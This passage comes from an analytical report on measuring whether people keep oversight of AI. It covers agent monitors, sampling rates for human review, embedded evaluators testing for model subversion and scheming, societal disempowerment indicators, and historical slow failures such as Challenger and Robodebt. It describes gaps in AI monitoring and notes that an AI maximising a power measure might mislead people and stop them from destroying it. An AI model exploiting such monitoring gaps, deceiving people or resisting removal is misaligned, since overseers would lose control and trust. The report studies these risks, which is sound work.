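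The headline figure also depends on where the judge draws the line for "AI-led" work. About 64% of the work was at least collaborative but not AI-led. If a slightly more generous judge moved a tenth of that work to "AI-led", the figure would rise from 26% to about 32%. A change of that size couldn't explain most of the increase since February, provided Anthropic rated the earlier work the same way.

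Anthropic could test the ratings by having people who know the work rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. A hundred tasks would be enough to estimate the AI-led share to within about nine percentage points, and the disagreements would show whether Claude's ratings are consistently higher or lower than theirs. The company should also keep the July task list for later comparisons. If it draws up a new list each time from what staff write about, it may leave out tasks that AI has taken over so completely that nobody mentions them.

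Even an accurate figure would show how much work is delegated to AI, but not how well people supervise it. People may supervise an AI-led experiment well, or they may approve its results without understanding them.

### One action in 47,000, and 50 records a week

Anthropic's second measurement relates more directly to oversight. It covers one group of monitors that check what agents are about to do and can block it. In August 2026 Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions and found that these monitors had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 actions in a month. The low rate could mean that agents rarely attempt dangerous actions, or that the monitors miss most of them. Anthropic would have to plant dangerous actions and count how many the monitors block to find out which.

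Other monitors read records of finished work. Each week they flag about 100,000 transcripts for further examination. Automated systems then choose about 50 of the highest-priority ones for human review, so people see about one flagged transcript in 2,000.

This is a sensible way to use reviewers' limited time if the ranking is good, but it limits what they can find. If 1% of the flagged transcripts contained something serious, there would be 1,000 such cases a week, and people reviewing 50 transcripts would see at most 5% of them, even with a perfect ranking. The share of transcripts that people review could also shrink without anyone deciding to reduce oversight. If agents became twice as active and people still reviewed 50 transcripts, that share would halve.

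The third measurement is how computing power was divided between AI development and safety research in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. Anthropic warns that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training an advanced model, so safety's share doesn't directly measure how much effort the company puts into it. A training run under way that week could also lower the share. Tracking the share over several years, with fixed rules for what counts as safety work, would be more informative.

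### Google DeepMind's 88%

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports a figure from Google DeepMind that looks very different: about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. The company saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, and attributed its latest model's unusually good score to more computing power and organisational investment.

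Google DeepMind's automation figure of 12% comes from counting changes to code, while Anthropic's 26% comes from rating research tasks of every kind. If a person writes one high-level instruction and an agent does the rest, the person has arguably steered the change, so Google DeepMind could include it in the 88% of changes steered by people. Anthropic could count the same work as AI-led. The two companies might therefore report these different figures even if they used AI in exactly the same way.

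"Steer or contribute" also covers everything from redesigning a program to typing a single sentence, so the 88% figure could stay constant for years while the typical human contribution shrank from the first to the second. By the end of November, the company's account of the effect on progress seemed to have changed. The News International reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's senior leaders, said that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

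### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outsiders have so far tested in depth one of these companies' claims about speed. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their contribution.

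METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions. The benchmark evidence uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

| Basis for the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
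| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI with other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The lower figure of 1.4 could mean that the index had underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that the company tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that an unusually slow period before late 2025 could also make the later progress look faster than it was.

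Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who saw only the released models could explain the data as a single jump followed by a return to the old pace. Internal data on unreleased models makes that explanation much less plausible. Access to internal data also let METR see when each model became available to most employees, which may be long before the public hears of it.

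METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, but Anthropic's staff didn't agree on the share. In informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work.

A twelvefold gain for researchers and a doubling for the company may be compatible. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), a METR employee who had no part in the assessment, points out that models improve through both better methods and more computing power. If each contributed half of the earlier progress and only the methods speed up, they must improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing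 power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour. The model is rough, but it shows why faster research can leave each human reviewer with far more to follow even when a company's overall progress has only doubled.

### The evidence METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had left out, which included:

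- important intermediate measurements of AI development;
- estimates of progress in algorithms;
- details of possible bottlenecks;
- forecasts for future models.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers go faster. This is a serious argument, especially to anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too quickly. But the redactions prevent other researchers from checking the most important parts of METR's reasoning. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would stop further acceleration over the next year, which outsiders have to take largely on trust.

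Anthropic also dropped METR's planned outside check of one of the company's three public measurements, the division of its computing power between capabilities and safety. Bot Mutiny reports that this happened midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) shows that a company can release some data of this kind. OpenAI published a record of how well its base models predict unseen text. METR then calculated that their prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, a calculation other researchers can repeat. However, OpenAI's data and METR's work at Anthropic both concern the speed of AI progress, and neither shows how well people still understand and direct it.

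### Embedded evaluators

Before 2026, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research argues that this is too late, because a model may cause harm while the company is still using it internally, and too narrow, because many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access close to an employee's, and can examine both the model and the procedures.

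Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such arrangements may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in the company's decisions. Its proposal is for companies to make specific safety claims that evaluators then try to confirm or refute. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four such claims about models that might subvert their developers:

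1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Demanding tests find no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. People or monitors would detect reasoning about it.

A claim that someone can refute is much better than a general assurance that oversight is adequate. But the first three claims concern the AI system's behaviour, and all four could be true while staff slowly stopped understanding the research. monika_j and Hobbhahn add claims about the monitors, including that they cover every internal use of AI. Checking the coverage claim could reveal gradual erosion. If monitors cover 95 of a company's 100 internal uses of AI, and staff then add 50 unmonitored uses, coverage falls from 95% to 63% although nobody has switched off a monitor.

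Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks at OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitored its internal agents as of 21 July 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this.

### The pilot at OpenAI

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its plan for six people to work within OpenAI for four months. They will look for subversion, or incentives towards it, in training, tests and internal use, and examine whether anyone would detect it.

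AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, provides a standard for judging such arrangements. It calls for independent evaluators from several organisations, public findings, protection from retaliation, and access equal to that of a company's own highly privileged employees. The companies' actual terms are narrower:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
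|---|---|---|
| Length | 11 weeks | Four months |
| Access | Internal data and interviews, but no direct use of unreleased models; Anthropic could decline requests | Limited to what the assessment needs, including selected unreleased models and training data |
| Redactions | Any non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
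| Right to explain the limits | Yes | Yes |

METR had not asked to use the unreleased models, so that limit was partly its own choice.

Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. The rule protects the company from rumours, but it seriously restricts anyone studying the gradual loss of oversight. An engineer's admission that "none of us really reads these any more" may be the best evidence available, and the company may have no document that proves it.

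In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot and the choice of partners, but argues that the pilot falls short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators employee-level access. Anthropic has similarly promised to embed evaluators from several organisations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and have them monitor its published metrics.

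### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees being willing to talk to them, and a dispute at OpenAI shortly before the pilot began raised doubts about that willingness. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

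The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. A company has to protect confidential information and could have a legitimate reason to discipline someone who shared it improperly. But employees who are unsure what they can share may tell evaluators less than the rules allow. Clear written permission to speak to embedded evaluators would better protect both the company and its employees.

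### Confidential reports to governments

Companies are often least willing to publish the measurements that reveal most about oversight. Chan and colleagues consider benchmark scores and staff surveys fairly harmless to disclose, but they consider data on AI's part in major decisions, defects that checks miss, and attempts at subversion much more sensitive. If publication stays voluntary, the public will probably learn much more about what AI can do than about whether people are still checking it.

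They propose confidential reporting to governments, possibly as totals for the whole industry. They suggest starting with AI's part in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the uses of computing power and computing's share of research spending. Totals would protect trade secrets, but they could hide the company a government needs to find. Suppose five companies each have ten incidents in one quarter. If four of them have eight in the next quarter and the fifth has 18, the total is still 50.

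In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing AI systems that companies deploy only internally, Apollo Research argued for more openness about such use. Its concerns included a misaligned system taking part in AI research, and companies gaining great power without anyone outside noticing. Laws such as California's SB 53 now require some reporting on internal use, but what companies report still depends on what they measure.

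Chan and colleagues' four priorities would not fill the gap that *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, also by Apollo Research, found in the testing of human reviewers. A government could ask each company for its reviewers' detection rate and the share of flagged records that people review. Neither number would help a competitor build a better model, so the usual argument for secrecy is much weaker here.

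### Whether a slow decline would show in time

The AI-led share of Anthropic's work rose so quickly, by more than four percentage points a month between February and August, that even a two-month-old report would have shown the increase. The companies' published figures are much less likely to show a decline in how well people oversee AI, because none of those figures measures it.

Short visits by evaluators have a similar weakness. In the earlier example of reviewers who gradually miss more errors, an evaluator who stayed four months would see them catch roughly 89, 88, 87 and 86 planted errors out of 100, a fall too small to distinguish from chance. The visit could still establish a baseline, but someone would have to repeat the same test later to detect the decline.

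The small amount of human review makes this harder. Anthropic's reviewers see about 650 transcripts a quarter. If the company replaced a tenth of them with planted failures, it would have 65 test cases, which could measure a 90% detection rate only to within about seven percentage points. To detect a fall from 90% to 84% with reasonable confidence, it would need a year of tests before the fall and another year after it. By contrast, Claude went from leading almost none of the company's research to leading a quarter of it in six months.

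A company could measure its reviewers' performance sooner by planting more failures, but if it planted 400 of the 650 transcripts they read each quarter, most of what they saw would be fake. To measure its reviewers quickly and still show them mostly real transcripts, Anthropic would need several times as many reviewers as it has now.

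## Indicators of human influence in the economy, the state and culture

Researchers have to look for indirect signs of how much influence people still have over a whole economy or legal system, because nobody can test one by planting errors, as a company can to check whether its reviewers still catch them. Kulveit and colleagues propose a list of such indicators, but acknowledge that it is hard to say what a healthy value would be because there is often no outside reference point for how well society's systems serve people.

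For the economy, "Gradual Disempowerment" suggests tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much AI spends without supervision. For culture, it suggests tracking how much widely consumed content AI creates and how many people have close relationships with AI systems. Its political indicators include the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can understand it, and AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces. The paper gives no current values for these indicators.

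### The closest available figures

Labour's share of GDP is the oldest relevant statistic. The US figure of about 60% comes from the University of Groningen and the University of California, Davis. The share measures what employers pay people, not what people decide. If an AI system starts choosing which loans a bank makes and the loan officers only sign the forms, labour's share doesn't change as long as the bank pays them the same salaries. The share can also fall without people losing influence, for example when a higher oil price increases oil companies' profits.

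Consumer spending, about 70% of US GDP according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, has a similar weakness as a measure of human influence. Its share of GDP would stay the same if AI shopping agents chose what families bought, because the statistics record who pays. The share would fall if the country spent more of its income on building railways, even if people had as much influence as before.

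Other statistics count users of AI. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an opinion article by the company executive Tony Bader, cites OECD figures showing that the share of companies using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025, in countries with available data. A company counts once whether its staff use AI to translate emails or to choose suppliers. The share can therefore double with little change in whether people or AI make the decisions. Once nearly every company uses AI, the share will barely rise, however many decisions companies hand over to it.

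*Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) cites a Gallup finding that about half of American workers reported using AI in January 2026. This figure depends on workers knowing that they use it. Armstrong and Shah point out that companies also get AI features through software they already have, so workers may use them without choosing to.

Wide use doesn't necessarily mean large effects. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy cites a 2026 working paper in which eight in ten senior executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their organisations. This could mean most use is still shallow, but a company can also hand decisions to AI without changing its headcount or output.

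### Indicators that need new data

None of these figures measures who makes the decisions. To measure AI's share of GDP, statisticians would first have to agree on which output to attribute to AI. If a law firm pays $1 million for an AI system and sells $10 million worth of contracts that the system drafted, AI's share of that revenue is 10% if it is based on what the firm paid for the system, but perhaps more than half if it is based on how much of the work the system did.

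Counting corporate decisions is harder still. A retailer's board might make 20 decisions a year while AI sets a million prices. AI's share of the major decisions is then almost 100% if each price counts as one, but zero if only the board's decisions count. Companies would also have to record how they reached each decision, and the adoption surveys don't collect this information.

Even with good data, each proposed indicator could mislead in both directions:

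| Indicator | Could rise while people keep their influence | Could stay level or fall while people lose influence |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP | Companies spend more on AI that follows detailed instructions | AI becomes half as expensive and does twice as much work |
| Major corporate decisions made by AI | Directors let AI carry out a policy they chose and can reverse | A manager signs each decision after AI has removed the alternatives |
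| Unsupervised AI spending | A company lets AI reorder supplies within a fixed budget | Staff approve every purchase without reading it |
| Widely consumed content made by AI | Film-makers use AI to produce scenes they planned | People make the content, but AI chooses what audiences see |
| Complexity of legislation | Parliament adds detailed protections for tenants | Short laws leave the important choices to agencies that rely on AI |
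| AI's role in courts and security | Courts use AI to transcribe more hearings | The same number of judges use AI risk scores but stop questioning them |

### A formal measure of human power

Researchers could try to measure people's influence directly instead of collecting many indicators. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a number from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence), but only as shorthand, and it does not specify how that influence is distributed among people. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that takes distribution into account, but they designed it as an objective for AI systems to pursue, not as a national statistic.

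They define a person's power as the ability to attain a wide variety of possible goals, whatever the person happens to want. For each goal, C is the probability that the person attains it when they try, with less credit the longer it takes. The person's power, in bits, is:

I = log₂(sum of C² over all possible goals)

Someone who can choose any one of eight outcomes with certainty has 3 bits of power, because 2³ = 8. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliability. A person with 64 possible goals has 6 bits if they can achieve any one of them with certainty, but only 4 bits if each has a 50% chance of success (64 × 0.5² = 16). Heitzig and Potham's reasoning allows any exponent above 1, but they consider 2 a natural choice.

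They combine different people's power as follows:

P = −log₂(sum of 2^(−ξ × I) over all people)

The parameter ξ (xi) sets how strongly the measure protects those with the least power. In an invented example with ξ = 1, Ana and Ben have 6 bits between them:

| | Ana | Ben | Simple sum | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 6 bits (64 outcomes) | 0 bits (1 outcome) | 6 | −log₂(1/64 + 1) ≈ −0.02 |
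| Equal | 3 bits (8 outcomes) | 3 bits (8 outcomes) | 6 | −log₂(1/8 + 1/8) = 2 |

Adding up Ana's and Ben's power gives the same total in both situations, but P is much higher in the equal one. In the unequal case, no gain for Ana could lift P above zero, but giving Ben a second option would raise it by almost 1. This matters for Davidson's prediction that a small group could become extremely powerful while humanity as a whole stays in control, because the sum could remain high even if most people had almost no power.

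### Why the measure is hard to apply to a country

Choosing ξ is an ethical decision. With ξ = 1, gains to one person who started with 1 bit of power can never justify taking away another person's last bit, but gains to two such people can. Protecting that last bit against any gains to 60 million others would require a ξ of about 26. Heitzig and Potham accept that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defend it as a way to protect minimal individual rights.

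The calculation also needs a model of how the world can change, a list of each person's possible goals, and a prediction of how people would behave when pursuing each goal. Heitzig and Potham analyse only small invented situations and plan to develop methods for larger ones.

A more basic problem is that every goal on the list counts equally. A citizen who lost the right to vote but gained a much wider choice of entertainment could therefore appear more powerful.

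The measure can also undervalue power that people share. Suppose two candidates are equally likely to win an election with millions of voters. One voter can barely affect the result, so each outcome has a probability of about 0.5 and contributes 0.25, for a total of 0.5. If one candidate then abolished elections and stayed in office, that outcome would contribute 1 and the other 0. Every citizen's measured power would rise, ignoring delays and everything else the candidate might do. Heitzig and Potham mention measuring the collective power of groups instead, which might avoid this result, but don't develop the idea.

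### Help with a decision, or the decision itself

The measure includes whatever people can achieve with AI's help. For example, suppose a town planner could carry out any of 16 plans before she had AI, giving her 4 bits of power. With AI she can carry out 64, or 6 bits. After years of relying on it, though, she could manage only four plans alone, or 2 bits. AI has made her more powerful as long as it works and does what she asks, and less powerful if it doesn't. Reporting her current power both with and without AI would be more informative than reporting either alone. Heitzig and Potham suggest making an AI system assume a small chance that it will start acting randomly or even working to reduce people's power, which would give it a reason to keep people less dependent on it.

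Help is harder to separate from displacement when a person and an AI system make a decision together. In the World Economic Forum article, Bader describes a recruiter who approves a hire from an AI-prepared shortlist. The recruiter has formal authority, but AI has already decided which candidates deserve attention. If AI reduces 1,000 applicants to ten and the recruiter picks one, AI has removed 99% of the applicants. It has also supplied two-thirds of the roughly 10 bits of information needed to choose one person from 1,000. However, if the recruiter wrote the selection criteria and AI applied them faithfully, much of the influence was still the recruiter's.

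Between 2023 and 2025, Armstrong and Shah's group at MIT conducted dozens of interviews at more than 20 companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing. Where companies used generative AI, people increasingly supervised tasks instead of carrying them out. The investment firm MFS, for instance, planned to have AI draft answers to potential clients' questions and staff edit them. An insurer planned to have field staff check AI's summaries of manuals instead of searching through the manuals themselves.

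Either change could help supervisors or displace them, depending largely on what they know. Someone who has used the insurer's manuals for years may notice that a summary has left out an important rule, but a newcomer who has read only summaries probably won't. Armstrong and Shah similarly say that a novice at Bristol Myers Squibb, where AI drafts parts of drug applications, couldn't rely on the tool because they couldn't check what it wrote. Across the companies, they found no consistent effect on the skills that jobs required. They also describe a use that clearly extends human oversight, in which auditors who used to examine a sample of a company's records can have AI look for anomalies in all of them.

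The study mostly covers large, established companies, and the researchers often interviewed managers instead of the staff whose jobs had changed. AI agents appeared only near the end of the study. Interviews about people's roles can't show how often supervisors change what AI produces.

Employment figures would have missed most of this shift, because the companies made no significant layoffs. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026) found a similar pattern in interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, with few layoffs but less hiring and many reorganised roles. Anthropic was studying its own customers, so companies that had tried AI and given up on it may be missing from the sample.

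People with the same job can keep very different amounts of influence when they use AI. Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026) studied 244 consultants working with GPT-4, an older model, and divided them into three groups: "cyborgs", who worked with AI throughout, "centaurs", who chose which parts of the task to give it, and "self-automators", who handed the task over. A survey that recorded only whether a person was "in the loop" would count all three groups as such.

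People can follow advice without losing influence. *Who's in Charge?* distinguishes disempowerment from deference, and a patient who follows a good doctor's advice may pursue their own goals more effectively. People's influence depends mainly on whether they could have chosen differently, and would have if the advice had been bad.

A company that uses AI to screen job candidates could partly test how independently its recruiters choose. When the AI rates two candidates as equally good, the company could show them to recruiters in random order. If recruiters chose the first candidate 80% of the time, instead of about 50%, the order would be determining many of the hires. Repeating the test each year would show whether recruiters were becoming less independent. The test would not cover candidates the AI had already removed, so the company would also have to return some of them to the list.

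### Tipping points and early warning

An early-warning system would have to estimate how long people would need to recover their influence, as well as how much they had delegated to AI. A high level of delegation doesn't show that a country has passed a tipping point, after which people can't recover their influence. For example, AI might make 40% of major business decisions in each of two countries. One might be able to return those decisions to people within months, while the other might no longer have anyone trained to make them.

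A warning threshold would have to leave enough time to respond. Suppose recovery became impossible once AI made 50% of major decisions, and its share was rising by five percentage points a year. If the statistics appeared a year late and new laws took three years to work, the threshold would have to be set at a published figure of 30%. If the share rose by ten points a year, it would have to be set at 10%, a level at which many people would still consider the problem remote. Nobody knows whether the critical value is 50%, or whether there is a single one.

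Junior hiring might give an earlier signal, because juniors who aren't hired now can't become experienced supervisors later. Armstrong and Shah report that hiring of junior software engineers has slowed, but it is unclear whether the cause is what AI already does or what employers expect it to do. Either could lead to fewer experienced supervisors. However, job postings can also fall for other reasons. Customer service postings, for example, began to decline a full year before ChatGPT was released.

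Kulveit and colleagues also want early warning of feedback loops between systems, for instance by tracking AI's part in lobbying and financial regulation. If AI companies' profits paid for lobbying that weakened the rules on AI, and weaker rules raised their profits, the process could accelerate. But profits, lobbying and deregulation would probably all increase during any AI boom. To show that one was driving another, researchers would need to know which changed first, and preferably to compare countries with different lobbying rules.

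### Indicators as targets

An indicator can become unreliable once people have a reason to improve the figure, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose a law allowed AI to make at most 20% of a company's major decisions. A company where AI made 50 out of 100 could comply by having a manager sign off on 30 of those 50. The official figure would fall from 50% to 20%, even if the manager changed none of the decisions.

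An independent office could instead examine a random sample of decisions to see whether anyone had considered an alternative. Such consideration would be harder to fake than a signature, but checking for it would cost much more. Using several indicators would also help, as long as no single easy trick could improve them all.

The problem is worse if an AI system pursues the target. Heitzig and Potham recommend that AI should only "softly" maximise their measure of human power, because it almost certainly misses some important aspects of power. They expect that a system using the measure might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped those people attain their goals. In their analysis, a system that makes people more capable would usually let them pause it but would prevent them from destroying it, because destroying it would permanently end its help. Measured human power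 would stay high even though people could no longer get rid of the system.

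## Slow failures of oversight in aviation, spaceflight, welfare and finance

Most of these social indicators don't exist yet, but organisations have lost oversight slowly before, and investigators have reconstructed how it happened. Two of the best-documented cases, airline cockpits and an Australian welfare scheme, involve automation. The other two, the US space shuttle and banking before 2008, mainly involve people who got used to a growing risk. There were warnings in all four cases, but the usual safeguards dealt with one flight, one debt or one bank at a time.

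### Challenger's damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Each joint was supposed to be sealed by two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup. Neither NASA nor Thiokol, which made the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) describes how both organisations came to accept more and more damage to them.

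| Flight | What engineers found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 1.3 mm into a main ring | Left it out of the top-level review before the next flight |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Accepted further erosion, because the predicted maximum was 2.3 mm and a ring had sealed in the laboratory with 2.4 mm missing |
| January 1985 | Soot had passed a main ring and heat had reached its backup | Called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
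| April 1985 | A main ring had lost 4.3 mm and never sealed, and its backup was eroded too | Imposed a formal launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row |

The damage in April 1985 was almost twice the predicted maximum. Managers blamed a leak test that had failed to reveal the bad ring, and raised the test pressure. But higher pressure blew more holes in the putty that protected the rings, so the test made the problem worse, as both NASA and Thiokol knew it could. In the joints near the nozzle, the share of flights with damage had already risen from 12% to 56% after an earlier increase in pressure, and it rose to 88% after this one.

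Engineers had objected to the joint since 1977. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned in writing that a failure could kill the crew. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying in the cold. Managers saw no link between temperature and ring damage because they looked only at flights with damage. Challenger launched with the joint at 31°F (−1°C). Including the flights without damage would have made the link obvious, because rings had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below but on only three of the 20 at 66°F (19°C) or above.

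NASA held a demanding review before every flight. But reviewers mainly checked whether new damage was within past experience, and every damaged ring that came home safely extended that experience. The review worked like the alarm in the earlier example, which compared each month only with the one before.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *System Effects*, calls this process the "normalization of deviance". Warning signs were mixed because a flight with damage was often followed by one without. Some seemed weak because they came from conditions that nobody expected to recur, such as the extreme cold of January 1985. Eventually the warning signs became routine. Top managers and safety staff knew about the problem but relied on the project's own engineers to tell them how serious it was.

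One of the commissioners, the physicist Richard Feynman, compared the decisions to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) disagrees, because someone playing Russian roulette knows that death may be imminent, whereas NASA's managers thought each launch was safe. If managers had knowingly gambled, replacing them might have been enough to fix the problem. NASA did move or retire the managers responsible, but 17 years later different people made much the same mistake.

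### What recurred before Columbia

Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing another seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. The shuttle's designers had not expected foam to come loose, but it repeatedly did, and NASA came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 an unusually large piece hit part of a booster. Managers gave the incident a lower status than earlier ones and postponed the deadline for a solution until after Columbia's flight.

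After Challenger, NASA redesigned the joint, set up systems to track trends and created a central safety office. The new joint never caused another accident, but the organisational changes did not last. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the safety office never received the direct authority over all safety work that the Rogers Commission had recommended. The shuttle budget lost 40% of its purchasing power over a decade, and NASA cut safety staff again. Safety offices at the space centres also got their money from the programmes they were checking.

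One reform even helped to hide the foam problem. NASA had begun labelling problems within past experience "in-family" so that unfamiliar ones would get more attention. Foam strikes got less attention because they came to count as in-family.

The investigators recommended a technical authority funded by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA set one up, but moved it back into its existing engineering organisations after the first flight following the accident.

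The shuttle flew 22 more missions without losing another crew before it retired in 2011. This is only weak evidence that it had become safer. Two of the first 113 missions had ended in disaster, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about 67% even if nothing had improved.

A more recent case suggests that the old habits are hard to remove. In 2024 several thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule as it carried two astronauts to the International Space Station. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) recounts that thrusters had also failed on both earlier uncrewed test flights, and that NASA had accepted the risk without resolving the cause. When managers discussed how to bring the astronauts home, some participants felt that they had to prove the capsule unsafe, as Thiokol's engineers had felt in 1986. This time NASA brought the capsule back empty,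 and nobody was hurt. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) quotes NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, as saying that "limited-touch" management of the contractor had left the agency without the knowledge to certify the spacecraft confidently.

### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Airline automation is harder to judge because it has made flying much safer. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), a safety advisory from a regional aviation group, reports that new cockpit technology has reduced the rate of fatal accidents, but also that pilots at three large airlines flew manually for less than five minutes of an average flight. At that rate, a pilot who handles the controls on 200 flights a year would get less than 17 hours of practice.

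This came about through a series of decisions. Manufacturers automated one task after another, and airlines encouraged pilots to use the new systems because they were precise and saved effort. Rules for crowded airspace also limit manual flying at cruising altitude, where aircraft fly with little vertical distance between them.

In 2009, an Air France flight from Rio de Janeiro crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot switched itself off. French investigators found that the pilots, who had not trained in manual flying at high altitude, stalled the aircraft and never recognised the stall. Other crews had earlier lost their speed readings in similar conditions and landed safely, so the problem had not seemed urgent.

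In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned that continuous use of automation could make pilots less able to recover an aircraft quickly. It cited flight data showing "an increase in manual handling errors", according to AVweb's *FAA Urges Maintenance Of Manual Flight Skills*. The agency encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand in suitable conditions, and in a later alert it asked them to include manual flying in their policies, training and proficiency checks.

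These alerts are recommendations, as is the current advice from the European regulator EASA, *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025). US regulators also adopted a rule in 2013 that requires airline pilots to practise in a simulator what to do when they lose reliable speed readings, the emergency the Air France crew faced.

It is unclear how much these measures have helped. Three years after its first alert, the FAA had not determined whether airlines were giving pilots more manual flying. Accident rates can't show the effect either, because fatal accidents are rare and aircraft, training and air traffic control have improved at the same time.

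The evidence is better on which skills need practice. A NASA study tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their physical control of the aircraft was mostly intact, even when they rarely practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of their position, working out what to do next and noticing that an instrument had failed. ACT ARC, a group that advises the FAA, cites this study as showing that such mental skills, which pilots also need to supervise an autopilot, fade quickly without practice. Five minutes of steering near the runway will do little to maintain them, so the most useful practice is probably in a simulator, where instructors can make the automation fail.

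### Robodebt

In 2015 the Australian government began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their income. It compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Where the two didn't match, it often divided the annual figure equally among the year's 26 fortnights.

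Suppose someone was unemployed for half the year, truthfully reported no income and received benefits. They then found a job that paid A$2,000 a fortnight and stopped claiming. Their income for the year was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The calculation therefore treated them as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, and produced a debt they didn't owe.

The welfare agency had long matched its data with tax records, and staff had sometimes used income averages. But an officer who found a mismatch normally investigated it, for instance by asking the employer for pay records. Under Robodebt, the person accused had to find old payslips and disprove the debt. The scheme sent 20,000 notices a week at its peak in 2017, according to the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*. If a proper check had taken two hours, checking every case would have required more than 1,000 full-time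 officers.

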